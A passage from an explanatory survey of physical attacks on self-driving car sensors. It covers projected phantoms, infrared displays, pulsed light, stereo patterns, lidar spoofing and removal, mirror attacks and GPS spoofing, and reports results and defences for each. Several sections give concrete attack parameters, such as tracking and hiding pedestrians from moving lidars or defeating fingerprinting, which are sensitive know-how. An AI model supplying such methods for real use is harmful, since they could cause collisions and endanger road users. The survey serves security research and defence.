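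Khan and Hasan simulated what the sensors would output if the attack succeeded, without building any of this equipment. They inserted a picture and a matching cluster of lidar points into 400 KITTI scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. A perception pipeline based on PointPillars detected 342 of the 400 false objects, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians, with average confidence scores of 0.75 and 0.56 respectively.

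It is unclear how much the matching picture contributed to the detections, because Khan and Hasan report no comparison with lidar points alone. PointPillars normally uses only lidar, and Sun and colleagues had already fooled it with false lidar points alone. The experiment shows that the pipeline accepts convincing data in both channels, as one would expect of a detector, but it does not show that anyone could produce such data on a road.

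### Filters, adversarial training and additional sensors

Cao and colleagues first tried filtering the camera and lidar data before detection. Of four filters, median smoothing worked best, reducing the altered cone's success rate from 100% to 66% without making an ordinary cone harder to detect. The attacks were not adapted to the filters, and the team noted that adaptive attacks can bypass all four.

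They also retrained the camera network on altered benches, which lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 69%. With a simplified form of adversarial training that used only two optimisation steps for each altered object, the rate was still 95%. Two steps were probably too few to produce strong examples to train on.

Tu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping one rooftop object throughout training and improving it with five updates for every update of the detector. They then added feature-denoising layers to the camera part of the network, which average each feature with similar ones elsewhere in the image. This is meant to smooth out the irregular features that an attack produces.

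| Defence on XENITH | Success rate of the rooftop attack |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| JPEG compression of the image | 49.6% |
| Adversarial training | 15.0% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 10.8% |

The last defence barely reduced accuracy on ordinary data, with average precision falling from 84.6% to 84.0%. It cut the share of hidden cars from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the share of attacks that created a false object fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to faulty matching of pixels and distant lidar points, which training on attacked data does not correct. They suggest that fusion should account for geometry and when each point was recorded. They also warn that the training may not protect against other kinds of attack, and they did not test it against false lidar points or patches on the road.

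Another option is to add sensors. Cao and colleagues suggest placing cameras and lidars far apart, because one shape would then have to fool them from very different angles. They also suggest adding radar. They tested neither idea, and noted that an object's shape affects radar data as well.

Software can also compare the detections of separate camera and lidar networks and raise an alarm when they differ. This might reveal a patch that affects only the camera, but Cheng and colleagues point out that the car still needs a way to determine which sensor to rely on. Self-supervised checks that compare the two data streams have the same problem. If the car brakes whenever the sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by disturbing either one.

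## Light, films and patterns that mislead cameras, from 2020

An attacker can switch a light on for one car and off for the next, and it leaves nothing behind for a road crew or the police to find, as a sticker on a sign would. Some of the attacks published since 2020 show the camera a false picture, while others exploit how a camera builds up an image or how a pair of cameras measures distance.

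### Projected phantoms

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested whether driver-assistance systems react to a "phantom", a picture without depth that appears only briefly. Both commercial systems they tested, a Tesla Model X (with hardware versions 2.5 and 3) and the Mobileye 630, treated phantoms as real objects. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2020, reports that phantoms could make a car brake, steer towards oncoming traffic or notify the driver of false road signs.

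The team first projected pictures of signs and people onto the road, and later hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard. Neither method requires access to the car, but the second requires control of what the billboard shows. A projected picture fades in bright surroundings because a projector can only add light to a surface, whereas a billboard produces its own light.

Accounts differ on how long the picture must be shown. Nassi and colleagues state on their project page that a stop sign shown on a billboard for 0.125 seconds made Tesla's Autopilot stop in the middle of the road. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), a news report, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye device. A camera that records 30 frames a second would capture the sign in three or four frames in 0.125 seconds and about twelve in 0.42 seconds. A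 driver could easily miss such a brief picture, but it may last long enough for a tracker that needs several detections.

The January version also proposes a detector that examines an object's context, its surface and the light it reflects. A real sign usually stands on a pole and reflects light as painted metal does, while a projected one takes on the texture of the road or wall behind it. The detector's area under the ROC curve is 0.99, which means that it would rank a random phantom as more suspicious than a random real object 99% of the time. How many real signs the car would ignore depends on where the designer sets the alarm threshold, which this score does not reflect. RSA Conference's *Securing Tesla and Mobileye from Split-Second Phantom Attacks* describes a later version made up of four neural networks, which need extra computing time to check each object.

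These tests measured how production cars behaved, which few other camera attacks have done. They apply to the hardware and software of 2020.

### Infrared light

People can see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, but the silicon in a typical camera sensor responds up to about 1,000. The coloured filters over the pixels let some near-infrared light through, so it appears in the image as red, purple or magenta. Many cameras have an extra filter to block it, but some car cameras omit this filter because infrared light can improve their images at night.

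A 2024 attack used this gap by reflecting an infrared laser off a traffic sign. According to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026), the attack needed a high-power beam and could not change its pattern while under way. An infrared torch shone through a printed transparent film can cast a chosen pattern on a sign without a laser.

Kühr and colleagues instead mounted a spinning display in front of the sign. Its blades carry infrared lights and turn so fast that a camera records a complete bright shape, while people see an almost transparent blur. The camera's exposure time t must last for at least one rotation, so

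t ≥ 1/f

where f is the number of rotations per second. At 50 rotations per second, the exposure must last at least 20 milliseconds. Cameras use much shorter exposures in bright daylight, which limits the attack to dawn, dusk, night and dim indoor spaces.

The attacker must attach the display to the sign but needs no access to the car or its model's internal parameters. A simulation tests many display positions on a picture of the sign and counts the misclassifications at each. The table shows the share of frames that each model misclassified indoors, by day, when the 30-centimetre display showed a full circle. The team chose the display's position using only the first two models.

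| Sign | Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | YOLO11 | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 km/h | ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| 30 km/h | ConvNeXt small | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the models recovered at 5 metres, too late for a car that needs 15 metres to stop. With the lights off and the blades still spinning, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small classified every image correctly, so the light caused their errors. When the team placed the display over the "S" of the stop sign, outside the recommended area, ResNet-50 misread only 1% of frames at 5 metres and 5% at 10 metres.

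In a car park, the team drove a car carrying the camera towards a 30 km/h sign, starting 30 metres away and going no faster than 10 km/h. A smaller display fooled seven classifiers in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the run. The classifiers did not control the car, so the test did not measure how the car would behave.

An infrared filter on the same sensor stopped the attack completely, and both classifiers read every image correctly. But a filter is hard to add to cars already on the road, and it removes infrared light that helps the camera at night. It also cannot block a display that uses visible light. Kühr and colleagues built such a display, and its blue, cyan and magenta circles made a classifier misread the stop sign in every frame from 5 to 20 metres.

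Software can help where a filter is impractical. The team's detector looks for very bright areas with too much red and blue around them. Depending on the test, it flagged 55% to 99% of attacked images, and it raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean ones. The rule is specific to one sensor, so each new camera model would need a different one.

### Flicker and the camera's rows

Many sensors expose their rows one after another. If a light flickers during this process, some rows receive more of it than others, and the image shows light and dark bands. The number of bands is roughly

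N = fT

where f is the flicker frequency and T the time from the first row's exposure to the last. A light that flickers 250 times a second produces five pairs of bands if T is 20 milliseconds. The bands disappear if each row's exposure covers a whole number of flicker cycles, because every row then receives the same amount of light. They are strongest with very short exposures.

According to earlier work summarised in *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026), attackers can time a light's flicker to add stripes to the image, make objects undetectable or imitate a traffic-light signal. They usually have to study the particular camera beforehand, and some attacks also need exact timing.

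Longer exposures reduce flicker but blur anything that moves. Software can also look for interference in the finished image. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a camera laser-attack detector that combines statistical and geometric features and is more than 90% accurate on a compact computer. Accuracy alone does not measure how often the detector would disturb normal driving. At 20 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames raises a false alarm every five seconds on average.

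### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Camera makers also reduce flicker by merging several exposures. The main purpose of this technique, called high dynamic range imaging, is to show bright and dark areas in one picture. A short exposure keeps detail in a bright sky, and a long one records a dark road. Merging works only if the light stays the same during all the exposures.

Domeke and colleagues break that condition with a pulsed lamp. The extra light in exposure b is proportional to

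Q_b = E × ∫ p(t) dt

where E is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera, p(t) is 1 during a pulse and 0 otherwise, and the integral covers the time of that exposure. One commercial sensor uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If a very short pulse arrives every 20 milliseconds, the longest exposure always contains two or three pulses. The middle one contains a pulse 31% of the time and the shortest only 4% of the time. The three exposures then no longer differ in brightness as the merging software expects. The attacker does not need to synchronise the lamp exactly or know how the software works.

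The team pointed a 2-watt lamp at seven cameras from 2 metres away in low light. To separate the effect of its pulses from ordinary glare, they also tested steady light of the same measured brightness and flashes at random frequencies. Compared with steady light, the pulses darkened 50% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% from a Wyze security camera by at least 80%. The Wyze camera switched on its night lighting in all ten trials with the pulses and in none of the twenty with the other lights. Under the pulses, three other cameras mostly produced brighter images than they did under steady light.

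Merged exposures plausibly contribute to the darkening, but their effect has not been fully isolated. One of the seven cameras did not merge exposures, yet the pulses still darkened 27% of its frames by at least half compared with steady light, though only 1% by at least four fifths. Manufacturers do not disclose how their software merges images, so Domeke and colleagues could observe only the result.

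They also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the OpenPilot driver-assistance software, in a parked car outdoors. The lamp stood 3 metres straight ahead, at a height of 1.5 metres. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone became less than half as bright. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare nearby. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way. During the attack it displayed neither. The car stayed parked, so the test did not measure braking or steering. The team also did not examine whether OpenPilot had detected the objects.

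Distance and daylight limit the attack. In simulation, its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and by day it changed the image's brightness by less than about 8% even at the closest range. The lamp must also shine straight into the camera from a few metres away, which is difficult to do with a moving car.

The proposed defence compares the brightness of each exposure with a recent reference and discards one that deviates too much. In 756 simulated night scenes with three exposures each, it found the corrupted exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. However, the team corrupted only the longest exposure, and discarding it loses detail in dark areas. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 1.5 metres. Sudden harmless changes in light could also trigger the defence.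 A sensor that captures bright and dark detail at the same moment would avoid the problem, but would require replacing the camera.

### Changes to the sensor's window

Someone who can touch the car may be able to alter the window in front of a sensor. A scratch there can spread a bright light into a streak across the image. A transparent film can bend light instead if it is slightly thicker on one side. For a small angle α between its two faces, it turns the light by about

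δ = (n − 1)α

where n is the film's refractive index. With n = 1.5 and α = 2 degrees, the view shifts by one degree, so an object 30 metres away appears about half a metre to the side. The same film would also bend a lidar's beams and so shift its points. If one film covered both sensors, they could agree on the wrong position.

Comparing readings from sensors behind separate windows, or comparing the camera's view with a map, could reveal such a shift. This requires extra hardware or an accurate map, and ordinary misalignment could cause false alarms.

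### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its disparity, the sideways difference between its two positions. The distance is

Z = FB/d

where F is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing between the lenses and d the disparity. A nearby object has a large disparity and a distant one a small disparity.

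Stereo depth calculations fail if the software pairs the wrong points. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two projectors to create a false obstacle close to the camera, as the software matched the light from one with the light from the other. Research on stereo attacks remained limited, and *DepthVanish* (2025) notes that most earlier work had been digital and white-box.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed that simple repeating patterns can change the measured distance to a real obstacle. On a striped surface, each stripe in the left image resembles several in the right one. If the stripes repeat every p pixels, the possible disparities are d, d + p, d − p and so on.

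Suppose FB is 120 and the obstacle is 12 metres away, so its disparity is 10 pixels. With stripes every 4 pixels, disparities of 6 and 14 fit almost as well, which would place the obstacle at 20 or 8.6 metres. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute the weakness to how cameras sample a scene in pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two images. Small differences from these steps can determine which of the near-identical matches is chosen, which would explain how an attacker can control the error without machine learning.

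On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The team also tested the Intel RealSense D435 camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports the same basic weakness across the sensors, algorithms and models.

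In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was. Half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. A car travels 5.6 metres in that time at 40 km/h, the highest speed the team tested in simulation. An attacker would need a projector with a line of sight to the surface, but no access to the victim's car. Unlike most of the infrared and pulsed-light experiments, this one showed how the error affected a driving decision. Making a real obstacle appear farther away might delay braking, but the reported road result concerns unnecessary braking.

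Existing defences did not stop the attack. The researchers' own defence uses the similarity scores that the software computes for each possible match. An ordinary surface usually has one clearly best match, while a repeating pattern has several with nearly equal scores, so the software can recognise the ambiguity and suppress the false distance. For neural networks, the researchers changed the models themselves. They tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle.

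Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker, so this defence could also prevent accidents. But if every match on a striped lorry is ambiguous, rejecting the false distances still leaves the car without the true one. The car then needs another way to measure the distance, and software that treats missing distances as empty road could drive it into the lorry.

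## Attacks on newer lidars and on moving vehicles, from 2022

Hiding a real obstacle from a car can cause a collision, whereas adding a false one usually makes the car stop. Early laser attacks mostly added objects because removing them was difficult. The 2017 saturation attack hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres square, for less than four seconds. Researchers have since made pedestrians and whole cars vanish from lidar data, including data from newer sensors and from a lidar on a car driving at 60 kilometres per hour.

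### False points that the lidar discards

Lidars measure very short distances poorly, so most lidars discard any point closer than a minimum distance. Cao and colleagues exploited this filter in *You Can't See Me* (2023). Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues explain in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) that the attack shifts all the points on an object to within the minimum distance, so the filter removes them.

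The VLP-16, for example, has a minimum range of 1 metre, and light takes 6.7 nanoseconds to travel that distance and back. The echo from a car 10 metres away arrives after 66.7 nanoseconds. If a stronger false pulse reaches the receiver 5 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar computes a distance of 0.75 metres. It selects this reading over the weaker true echo, then discards it as too close, so nothing appears in that direction.

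The attack removed about 4,000 lidar points, enough to hide a pedestrian. It works only if the attacker can predict when the lidar will fire, and only on sensors with a minimum range. It therefore does not work on the Hesai XT32, a newer lidar that has no minimum range.

### How newer sensors resist a planned pattern

Most earlier attacks had targeted the VLP-16, so Sato and colleagues examined nine lidars: three older Velodyne models and six newer ones from Leddar, Ouster, Intel, Livox, Hesai and Robosense. Their main attack measurements cover seven of the nine.

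With better optics and electronics, the team placed more than 6,000 false points in the VLP-16's data, across more than 80 degrees. The points could form letters, a person or a car, with position errors of about 10 centimetres within a scan and 35 centimetres between scans. A nearby car returns about 2,000 points, so the attacker could imitate one completely. Sun and colleagues had warned that a detector might not recognise a fake with around 1,500 points, and their CARLO defence relies on false cars being sparse.

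The team could draw a chosen pattern on only one of the seven lidars, the VLP-16. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so false points come in pairs at the same distance. Each of the five newer models has one of two features that makers added to prevent interference between lidars.

Four of them randomise their firing times. If the attacker misjudges the firing time, the false point lands at the wrong distance. On the Robosense Helios, the interval between pulses varied with a standard deviation of about 5 nanoseconds, or 0.75 metres. On the Livox Horizon, it varied over a range of 0.3 microseconds, so a point could land more than 20 metres from its intended position. Each point shifts by a different amount, and a planned car becomes a scattered cloud. (The study lists distances about twice as large as d = ct/2 gives and uses them in its simulations, which may therefore overstate the protection.)

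The fifth, the XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting. It sends two pulses for each measurement and apparently accepts an echo only if its pulses are separated by the same gap. False signals can pass this check only by chance, and about 100 false points got through.

The team simulated these effects on several detectors. With detectors trained on KITTI data, firing randomisation cut the average success rate of injection from 80–100% to 16–34%. But injection still succeeded 90% and 100% of the time against versions of the PointPillars detector trained on two other datasets. Those versions could detect a car from as few as ten points. Fingerprinting at the XT32's level reduced injection success by only 3% on average, because 100 points are often enough to create a false car.

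### High-frequency removal

Hiding an object takes less precision than creating one, because the attacker only has to destroy its shape. Sato and colleagues did this by firing pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar does, so that at least one false pulse arrives during every measurement, no matter when the lidar fires. The affected points then appear at random distances and no longer show the object's shape.

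| Lidar | Protection | Points removed within the attacked angle |
|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 78.1% |
| VLP-32c | Two lasers fire together | 72.2% |
| Livox Horizon | Random firing times | 79.9% |
| Intel L515 | Random firing times | 91.3% |
| Robosense Helios | Random firing times | 24.8% |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 2.1% |

The Helios figure is low mainly because this lidar has an unusually tall field of view. In the central part of that field, where cars and people appear, the attack removed about as many points as on the other models. The Ouster lidar lost only 28 points, but the team had no laser that matched its wavelength, so the result is weak evidence that it is secure.

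In an outdoor test, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. The team then used the measured removal rates in a driving simulator, where Apollo approached a stationary car at 40 kilometres per hour. When the attack began at least 18 metres from the stationary car, Apollo hit it in all ten runs with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios, but never with the XT32.

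Fingerprinting therefore looked like a strong defence against removal. More complex fingerprints would need more pulses per measurement, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. Splitting that power among N pulses reduces the range to about 1/√N of its single-pulse value, so four pulses halve it. Sato and colleagues recommended random firing for all future lidars because it barely reduces range or eye safety, although it does not stop high-frequency removal.

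### Aiming at a lidar 110 metres away

These measurements used stationary lidars. Previous attacks on moving lidars had worked at speeds of at most 5 kilometres per hour and a range of about 15 metres. Aiming gets much harder with distance, since a one-degree error at 100 metres puts the laser 1.7 metres off target.

In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented a roadside system with three parts:

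- **Tracking.** An infrared camera looks for the lidar's own laser light. It found three different lidars at 20 metres in at least 90% of trials, whereas a detector trained on ordinary photographs of one lidar failed at 10 metres. A neural network processes several successive frames together, which helps it ignore brief ghost images that the lidar's strong light causes in the camera lens. A Kalman filter estimates the lidar's position when a detection fails.
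- **Aiming.** A motor turns the laser to follow the car horizontally. The system has no vertical tracking, so it requires a flat, straight road and a lidar of known height.
- **Spoofing.** A wide beam compensates for small aiming errors. At 60 kilometres per hour, it removed 93% of a pedestrian's points at 10 to 20 metres, compared with 63% for a narrower beam.

The team tested the system on a private road. A person drove the car at speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour, four times at each speed, with a Livox Horizon on the roof. The attack began about 110 metres away and was meant to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

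When the car was travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, the detector missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, which is about the braking distance at that speed, excluding the driver's reaction time. To hide the pedestrian completely, the attack apparently had to remove at least 95% of the points.

### An adaptive attack on fingerprinting

Sato and colleagues also designed a removal attack specifically for lidars with fingerprinting. Suppose the lidar accepts a small timing error T_α when it checks the gap between pulses, and the attacker's pulses arrive at intervals of T_A. The chance of passing the check is then roughly

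P = min(1, T_α / T_A)

One attempt in ten succeeds if the interval between pulses is ten times the permitted error, and every attempt succeeds if the interval is no longer than the error. The attacker therefore needs very rapid pulses, but a laser that fires that fast overheats and loses power.

The adaptive attack fires only while the lidar scans the object, so the laser can cool for up to 97% of the time. The attacker detects the lidar's light to estimate roughly when it scans each direction. The XT32 had prevented every simulated collision, but the adaptive attack removed 96% of its points in the targeted area. It removed all of them on another fingerprinting lidar, the Hesai AT128. The older attack had removed at most 20%. In an outdoor test with a stationary XT32, a parked car 12 metres away disappeared from Apollo's detections 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

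The results with a moving car are harder to interpret. The table compares how often the detectors missed the pedestrian with and without an attack. The attack figures are for 60 kilometres per hour.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, high-frequency attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
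| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the Horizon, the attack clearly caused the misses beyond 10 metres. With the AT128, the adaptive attack had a large effect beyond 40 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about as often with the attack as without it. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results at short range mainly to scans in which their device failed to detect the lidar's light and so did not fire. They expect to reduce this problem by predicting the timing from earlier scans.

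The team also tried injection against the older VLP-32c, whose firing times are predictable, on a car moving at 60 kilometres per hour. A false wall averaged more than 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it. Random firing would prevent this attack.

### Effects on a driving system

In their final test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small experimental vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware with a VLP-32c lidar. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. With high-frequency removal, it failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it. When they injected a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped and stayed there until the attack ended.

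This was the first laser attack on a lidar to affect a real vehicle under the control of driving software, but the conditions were much easier than in traffic. The vehicle reached at most 5 kilometres per hour in the removal test and 15 in the injection test, on a private road at night. A person drove in the 60 kilometre-per-hour tests, so the lidar data did not affect the car's movement. No test combined high speed, automated driving and a newer lidar.

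The study argues that adding cameras or radar would not be a sufficient defence, partly because the attack worked on a complete driving system. But the vehicle in that test detected obstacles with lidar alone, so its crash does not show whether combining lidar with other sensors would stop the attack. The team did not test the proprietary lidars used in robotaxis. It reported the attack to companies that develop highly automated cars before publishing.

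### Mirrors instead of lasers

An attacker can also redirect the lidar's own light. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors, which cost about 60 dollars in total. A pulse that hits a mirror may travel on to another surface and return by the same route. The lidar assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so it reports the distance

d = d₁ + d₂

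where d₁ is the distance from the lidar to the mirror and d₂ the distance from the mirror to the other surface. If the mirror is 6 metres away and a wall is 5 metres from the mirror, the lidar reports a point 11 metres away, behind the mirror. Many such points can look like an object.

A mirror can also hide an object behind it by deflecting the lidar's pulses elsewhere. In a test with a stationary car, a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror kept a traffic cone 4 metres ahead out of the lidar data at all four angles tested. The mirror itself did not appear as an obstacle either.

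Yahia and colleagues created a false object by placing an array of mirror tiles at the corner of a junction. Autoware labelled the reflection from two tiles "unknown", but classified the reflection from four tiles as a car with 65% confidence and from six tiles as a car with 74%. When Autoware drove the test car towards the six-tile array at 8 kilometres per hour, the car stopped for the false obstacle. Depending on the angle of the mirrors, it stopped either well before the turn or abruptly in the middle of it.

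Random firing and fingerprinting should not help against the mirror attack, because the returning pulses are genuine. A thermal camera can help, as it showed the mirror as a cool patch on warm asphalt and no separate heat source where the lidar reported a car. This works less well in hot weather, when the mirror and the road may have similar temperatures. The tests took place at low speed on a closed site, so it is unclear how long the attack would work on a car approaching faster.

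### Testing current detectors with ATLAS

The older laser experiments mostly used detectors that researchers have since improved upon. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine later models on simulated attacks. They altered 195 drives from the Waymo Open Dataset in twelve ways to make a benchmark of more than 460,000 point clouds. Attacks alternate with clean data every 32 scans, or about 3.2 seconds.

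Six of the versions add a false car 15 to 20 metres ahead, using 100 to 1,000 points copied from real vehicles. In three of these six, the false car moves with the automated car, and in the other three it stays in one place. Other researchers have injected far more points, 4,200 with lasers and 16,000 with electromagnetic interference. The remaining six versions remove 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide, at rates measured on the AT128 in the moving-vehicle study.

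The table shows each detector's average precision on clean data, and the attacks' success rates for the largest stationary false cars and for the widest removal sector.

| Detector | Scans used together | Average precision, clean data | False car detected | Real car hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
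| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors resist removal attacks better but are more likely to detect false cars. But the number of scans may matter more than accuracy. DSVT, which uses only one scan, is almost as accurate as MSF-8f, but its results are closer to those of the less accurate single-scan models. CenterPoint-4f is less accurate than DSVT, yet its results are closer to those of the other multi-scan models.

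The researchers also suspect that a common training method, which pastes cars from one scan into another, may teach detectors to accept cars that violate the geometry of the scene. The pasting resembles an injection attack. They did not report training the same detector without pasted cars, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Adding a memory module improved resistance to removal attacks but not to injection.

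Using several scans also did not help when a whole object vanished. The simulated attack removed every point in a 20-degree sector and succeeded against all nine detectors in 94% to 100% of cases. These rates count only scans in which the simulated laser fired. They also treat a car as hidden if the detection overlapped it too little, so some "hidden" cars may still have appeared in the output.

The injection attacks barely changed ordinary accuracy scores, so a manufacturer that checked only those scores would miss the vulnerability. CenterPoint's average precision fell only from 65.7 to 65.2, although it accepted about a third of the largest stationary false cars as real.

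### Recovering a jammed scan

High-frequency removal produces an unusual pattern of random points, so software could detect the attack, raise an alarm and slow the car down. Slowing down does not reveal what is in front of the car, so Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the missing objects in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*.

Their method uses data that a lidar normally discards. The receiver records a full waveform for each measurement, showing the strength of the returning light over time. The lidar keeps only one peak, usually the strongest. During an attack, that peak is typically the attacker's false pulse, but the waveform still contains the weaker true echo.

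Many newer lidars also measure in several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses reach all the receivers together. True echoes differ because each comes from a different part of the scene. A neural network called PULSAR-Net uses this difference, along with the strength and timing of the pulses, to mark the false ones. If A is the recorded waveform and M is 1 at the marked positions and 0 elsewhere, the cleaned waveform is

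A′ = A × (1 − M)

The lidar software then takes the highest remaining peak as the true echo.

Yoshida and colleagues trained the network only on simulated data. They converted point clouds from KITTI and nuScenes into waveforms and added false pulses with slightly irregular timing. The training used labels, which the simulation generated automatically by recording which pulses were false. Unlike in self-supervised pre-training, the network learned to recognise a specific kind of attack.

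On simulated data, the method recovered at least 82% of the hidden vehicles, at least twice as many as a simple baseline. With a real lidar under attack, it recovered 92% in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests.

Cars on the road cannot simply install this defence as software, because it needs waveforms that most lidars do not output. The team worked with a lidar supplier to obtain them. The waveforms from a typical scan contain 32 × 1,800 × 800 values, about 46 million, while the finished point cloud has at most 57,600 points if each measurement yields one point. The network is designed to detect pulses from an outside laser, so it offers no obvious protection against a mirror that returns the car's own light.

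## Maps and positioning as targets, 2018 to 2026

A sticker or a laser at the roadside cannot alter a car's stored map, so the map can expose errors in the sensor data. If the camera detects a stop sign where the map has none, one of the two is wrong. Tencent's stickers created a false lane into oncoming traffic, which a map of the junction would also have exposed.

Comparing camera input with a map only works if the map is current. Conventional high-definition maps rely on manual annotation and go out of date quickly, as Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*. Roadworks can change lanes and signs in a single morning, and correct camera readings will then conflict with the map until somebody updates it.

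### A conflict between map and camera

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour and its camera detects a stop sign that the map does not list. Either an attacker has put up a false sign or a road crew has put up a real one. The car could follow one of three rules:

| Rule | The sign is false | The sign is real and new |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the map | The car correctly drives on | The car drives through the roadworks without stopping |
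| Trust the camera | The car stops for no reason | The car correctly stops |
| Slow down and keep checking | The car loses a few seconds | The car can still stop once it has confirmed the sign |

Slowing down gives the car time to look for other evidence, such as cones, workers or crossing traffic. It also lets the car decide later, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A car that needs 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour needs about 4 metres from 15 miles per hour.

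Slowing down also helps when the map lists a sign that the camera misses. Some patterns, such as RP2 in the tests by Wang and colleagues, hide a sign well from a distance but poorly close up, so a slower car can still stop after detecting the sign late. But an attacker could use one false sign to slow every automated car that passes, and on a fast road a car that slows for no visible reason may be hit from behind.

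A car also needs to know its own position to find the right entry in the map. *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Shen, 2022) describes an attack on software that uses the car's position to decide where in the camera image to look for a traffic light. In one example, the car faced a red light but detected the green light at the next junction instead. In another, it found no light in the selected area and stayed at the stop line even though the light was green.

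### From a false position to a wrong turn

A satellite receiver, such as one for the American GPS, calculates its position from the signals of several satellites. Civilian signals historically carried no proof of origin, so an attacker can transmit stronger counterfeit signals and make the receiver calculate a false position. Europe's Galileo system now offers authentication, but most automated vehicles on the road have older receivers that cannot use it, according to Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*. (GNSS is the general term for satellite positioning systems.)

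In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied how a false position could mislead a driver who follows a navigation app. Earlier attacks set the position at random. Drivers notice this when the app gives an instruction that doesn't fit the road, such as a left turn where there is only a wall, which easily happens with random positions. According to the news site Security Affairs, the team instead shifted the position slightly, so that the false route matched the shape of the real roads.

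For example, a driver is heading north, and the attacker shifts the reported position to a parallel street 200 metres to the east. The app plans a route from there and announces a left turn in 100 metres. If the real street also has a left turn in 100 metres, the driver takes it. The false position turns left as well, so the app detects no deviation. If all the later turns also match, the app announces the destination when the driver is 200 metres west of it.

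Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation and are not affected by radio signals, so they can expose a false satellite track that turns left when the car turns right. They can miss a false route whose distances and turns match the real one, and many cities have regular street grids where several routes match. In *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir used these patterns to find false routes that pass an inertial check. Their spoofing system also accounts for traffic, traffic lights and stop signs, so that the false track stops and starts at plausible times.

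Sophos' *How to spoof someone's GPS navigation to send them the wrong way* (2018) reports that Zeng and colleagues saw the most promise in using a camera to compare landmarks with the map.

### When satellite positioning takes over

Highly automated cars need to know their position to within centimetres, so they combine satellite positioning with inertial sensors and a lidar locator, which matches laser scans to a stored map. Researchers widely believed this combination would defeat satellite spoofing, because one false source could not determine the position alone. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested this belief on Baidu Apollo's positioning software, which has a reported average error of 5.4 centimetres.

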